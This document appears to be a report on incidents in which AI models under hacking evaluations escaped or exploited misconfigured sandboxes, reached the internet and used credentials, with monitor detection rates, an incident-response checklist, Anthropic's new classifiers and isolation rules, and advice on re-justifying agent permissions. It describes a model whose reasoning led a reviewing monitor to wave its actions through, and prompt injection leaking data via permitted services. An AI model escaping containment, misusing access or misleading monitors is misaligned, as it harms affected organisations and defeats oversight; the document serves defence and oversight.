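| Model in the incident | Share of actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it |

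Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the reviewing model to classify Mythos 5's actions as permitted. But with the research model, the reviewing model flagged nothing in the actions and their results. Each transcript is therefore worth reviewing twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

The live monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents caught all this behaviour reliably. But Anthropic designed them with these incidents in mind, so they may do worse on a different kind of failure.

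Isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The barrier that contained Claude also blocked their software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. An attack may also look normal in the logs. If a prompt injection makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this adds delay.

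### Responding to a failure

AISI's and Anthropic's accounts, together with the earlier cases of stolen keys, suggest this order for a response:

1. **Stop the runs.** AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.
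2. **Isolate the machines.** Staff should cut their connections but not wipe them yet. A throwaway machine normally resets after each check, which would destroy the evidence.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This includes every key the agent could have reached and every account it created. Amiet obtained the same Qodo administrator key twice because the company had not replaced it, and later agents in the UK test reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.
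4. **Notify the people affected.** AISI told GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agent had left there, and helped to notify the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July.
5. **Search for similar cases.** If part of the email assistant fails, staff should recheck every message it has cleared since its last successful test.
6. **Publish an account.** Anthropic published on 30 July and AISI on 4 August, each a week after it had begun to investigate.

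These steps can overlap. A thief can use a stolen credential from anywhere, so staff should revoke it without waiting to isolate every machine. Anthropic could also have notified the affected organisations sooner. It had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July but told them on Monday, a long delay for a company whose credentials have been taken.

Because Anthropic published quickly, it later had to correct its July account, which had missed the fourth incident and put too much of the blame on the test set-up. Publishing early was still worthwhile because it let others look for the same problem. Anthropic's own review began two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident.

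AISI and Anthropic also asked METR for an independent investigation. Anthropic's agreement runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### Anthropic's changes of 31 August 2026

On 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its monitoring had also neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It usually reviewed only a sample of their transcripts, after the runs had finished. It announced these changes:

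- A new classifier watches internal hacking tests live. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Anthropic moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation and set unreleased models to look for weaknesses in the isolation software.
- A similar classifier watches higher-risk training. Anthropic adapted it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring.
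- Later review now covers most of the company's internal use of its most advanced agents.
- Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of rules. They include the checks described above, apart from the dummy credentials, and a live monitor that knows what the test permits. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model itself, and the key for that connection stays outside.

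Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found several cases in which models had made use of a misconfigured sandbox, though none compromised an outside system. Misconfiguration is apparently common even at a company that had just been looking for it, which is a good reason to repeat the checks before every run.

Anthropic resumed its internal and external hacking evaluations under the new rules. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff could review them or install a newer classifier.

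### When to justify a permission again

AISI's judgement about open internet access went out of date as models became more capable. Anthropic says its own practice changed in a similar way. By 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic considers this acceptable where other measures limit the damage, so those measures have to improve as Claude's access grows.

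Whoever is responsible for a permission should justify it again after any of these changes:

| Change | Why the earlier decision may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new model | A more capable model may find a way out that its predecessor missed, while a cheaper or older one may be easier to manipulate |
| A new or updated tool | An update may let the tool run code, and the operator of a remote tool can change it after approval |
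| A new data source | Outsiders may be able to write to it |
| A new address on an allowlist | Data can leave through any function available there |
| A repaired sandbox | The repair may miss a flaw, as OpenAI's did |
| A change in monitoring | The permission may have been acceptable only because someone would notice its misuse |

Permissions can also build up without review. According to Anthropic, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without asking the user. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run code in a programming language, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

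Putting an expiry date on permissions helps with this. If nobody renews a permission, the checker loses it, and someone who still needs it will complain. For internet access, another question under Anthropic's new rules is whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

Suppose the company replaces the email assistant's reading model. Staff can repeat the trial messages and confirm that the mail software still rejects anything except the four verdicts. This may be enough, because the model has no tools. If they also want the model to read a folder that suppliers can upload to, they should first work out what private data would be in the same session as the suppliers' text, and how that data could leak.
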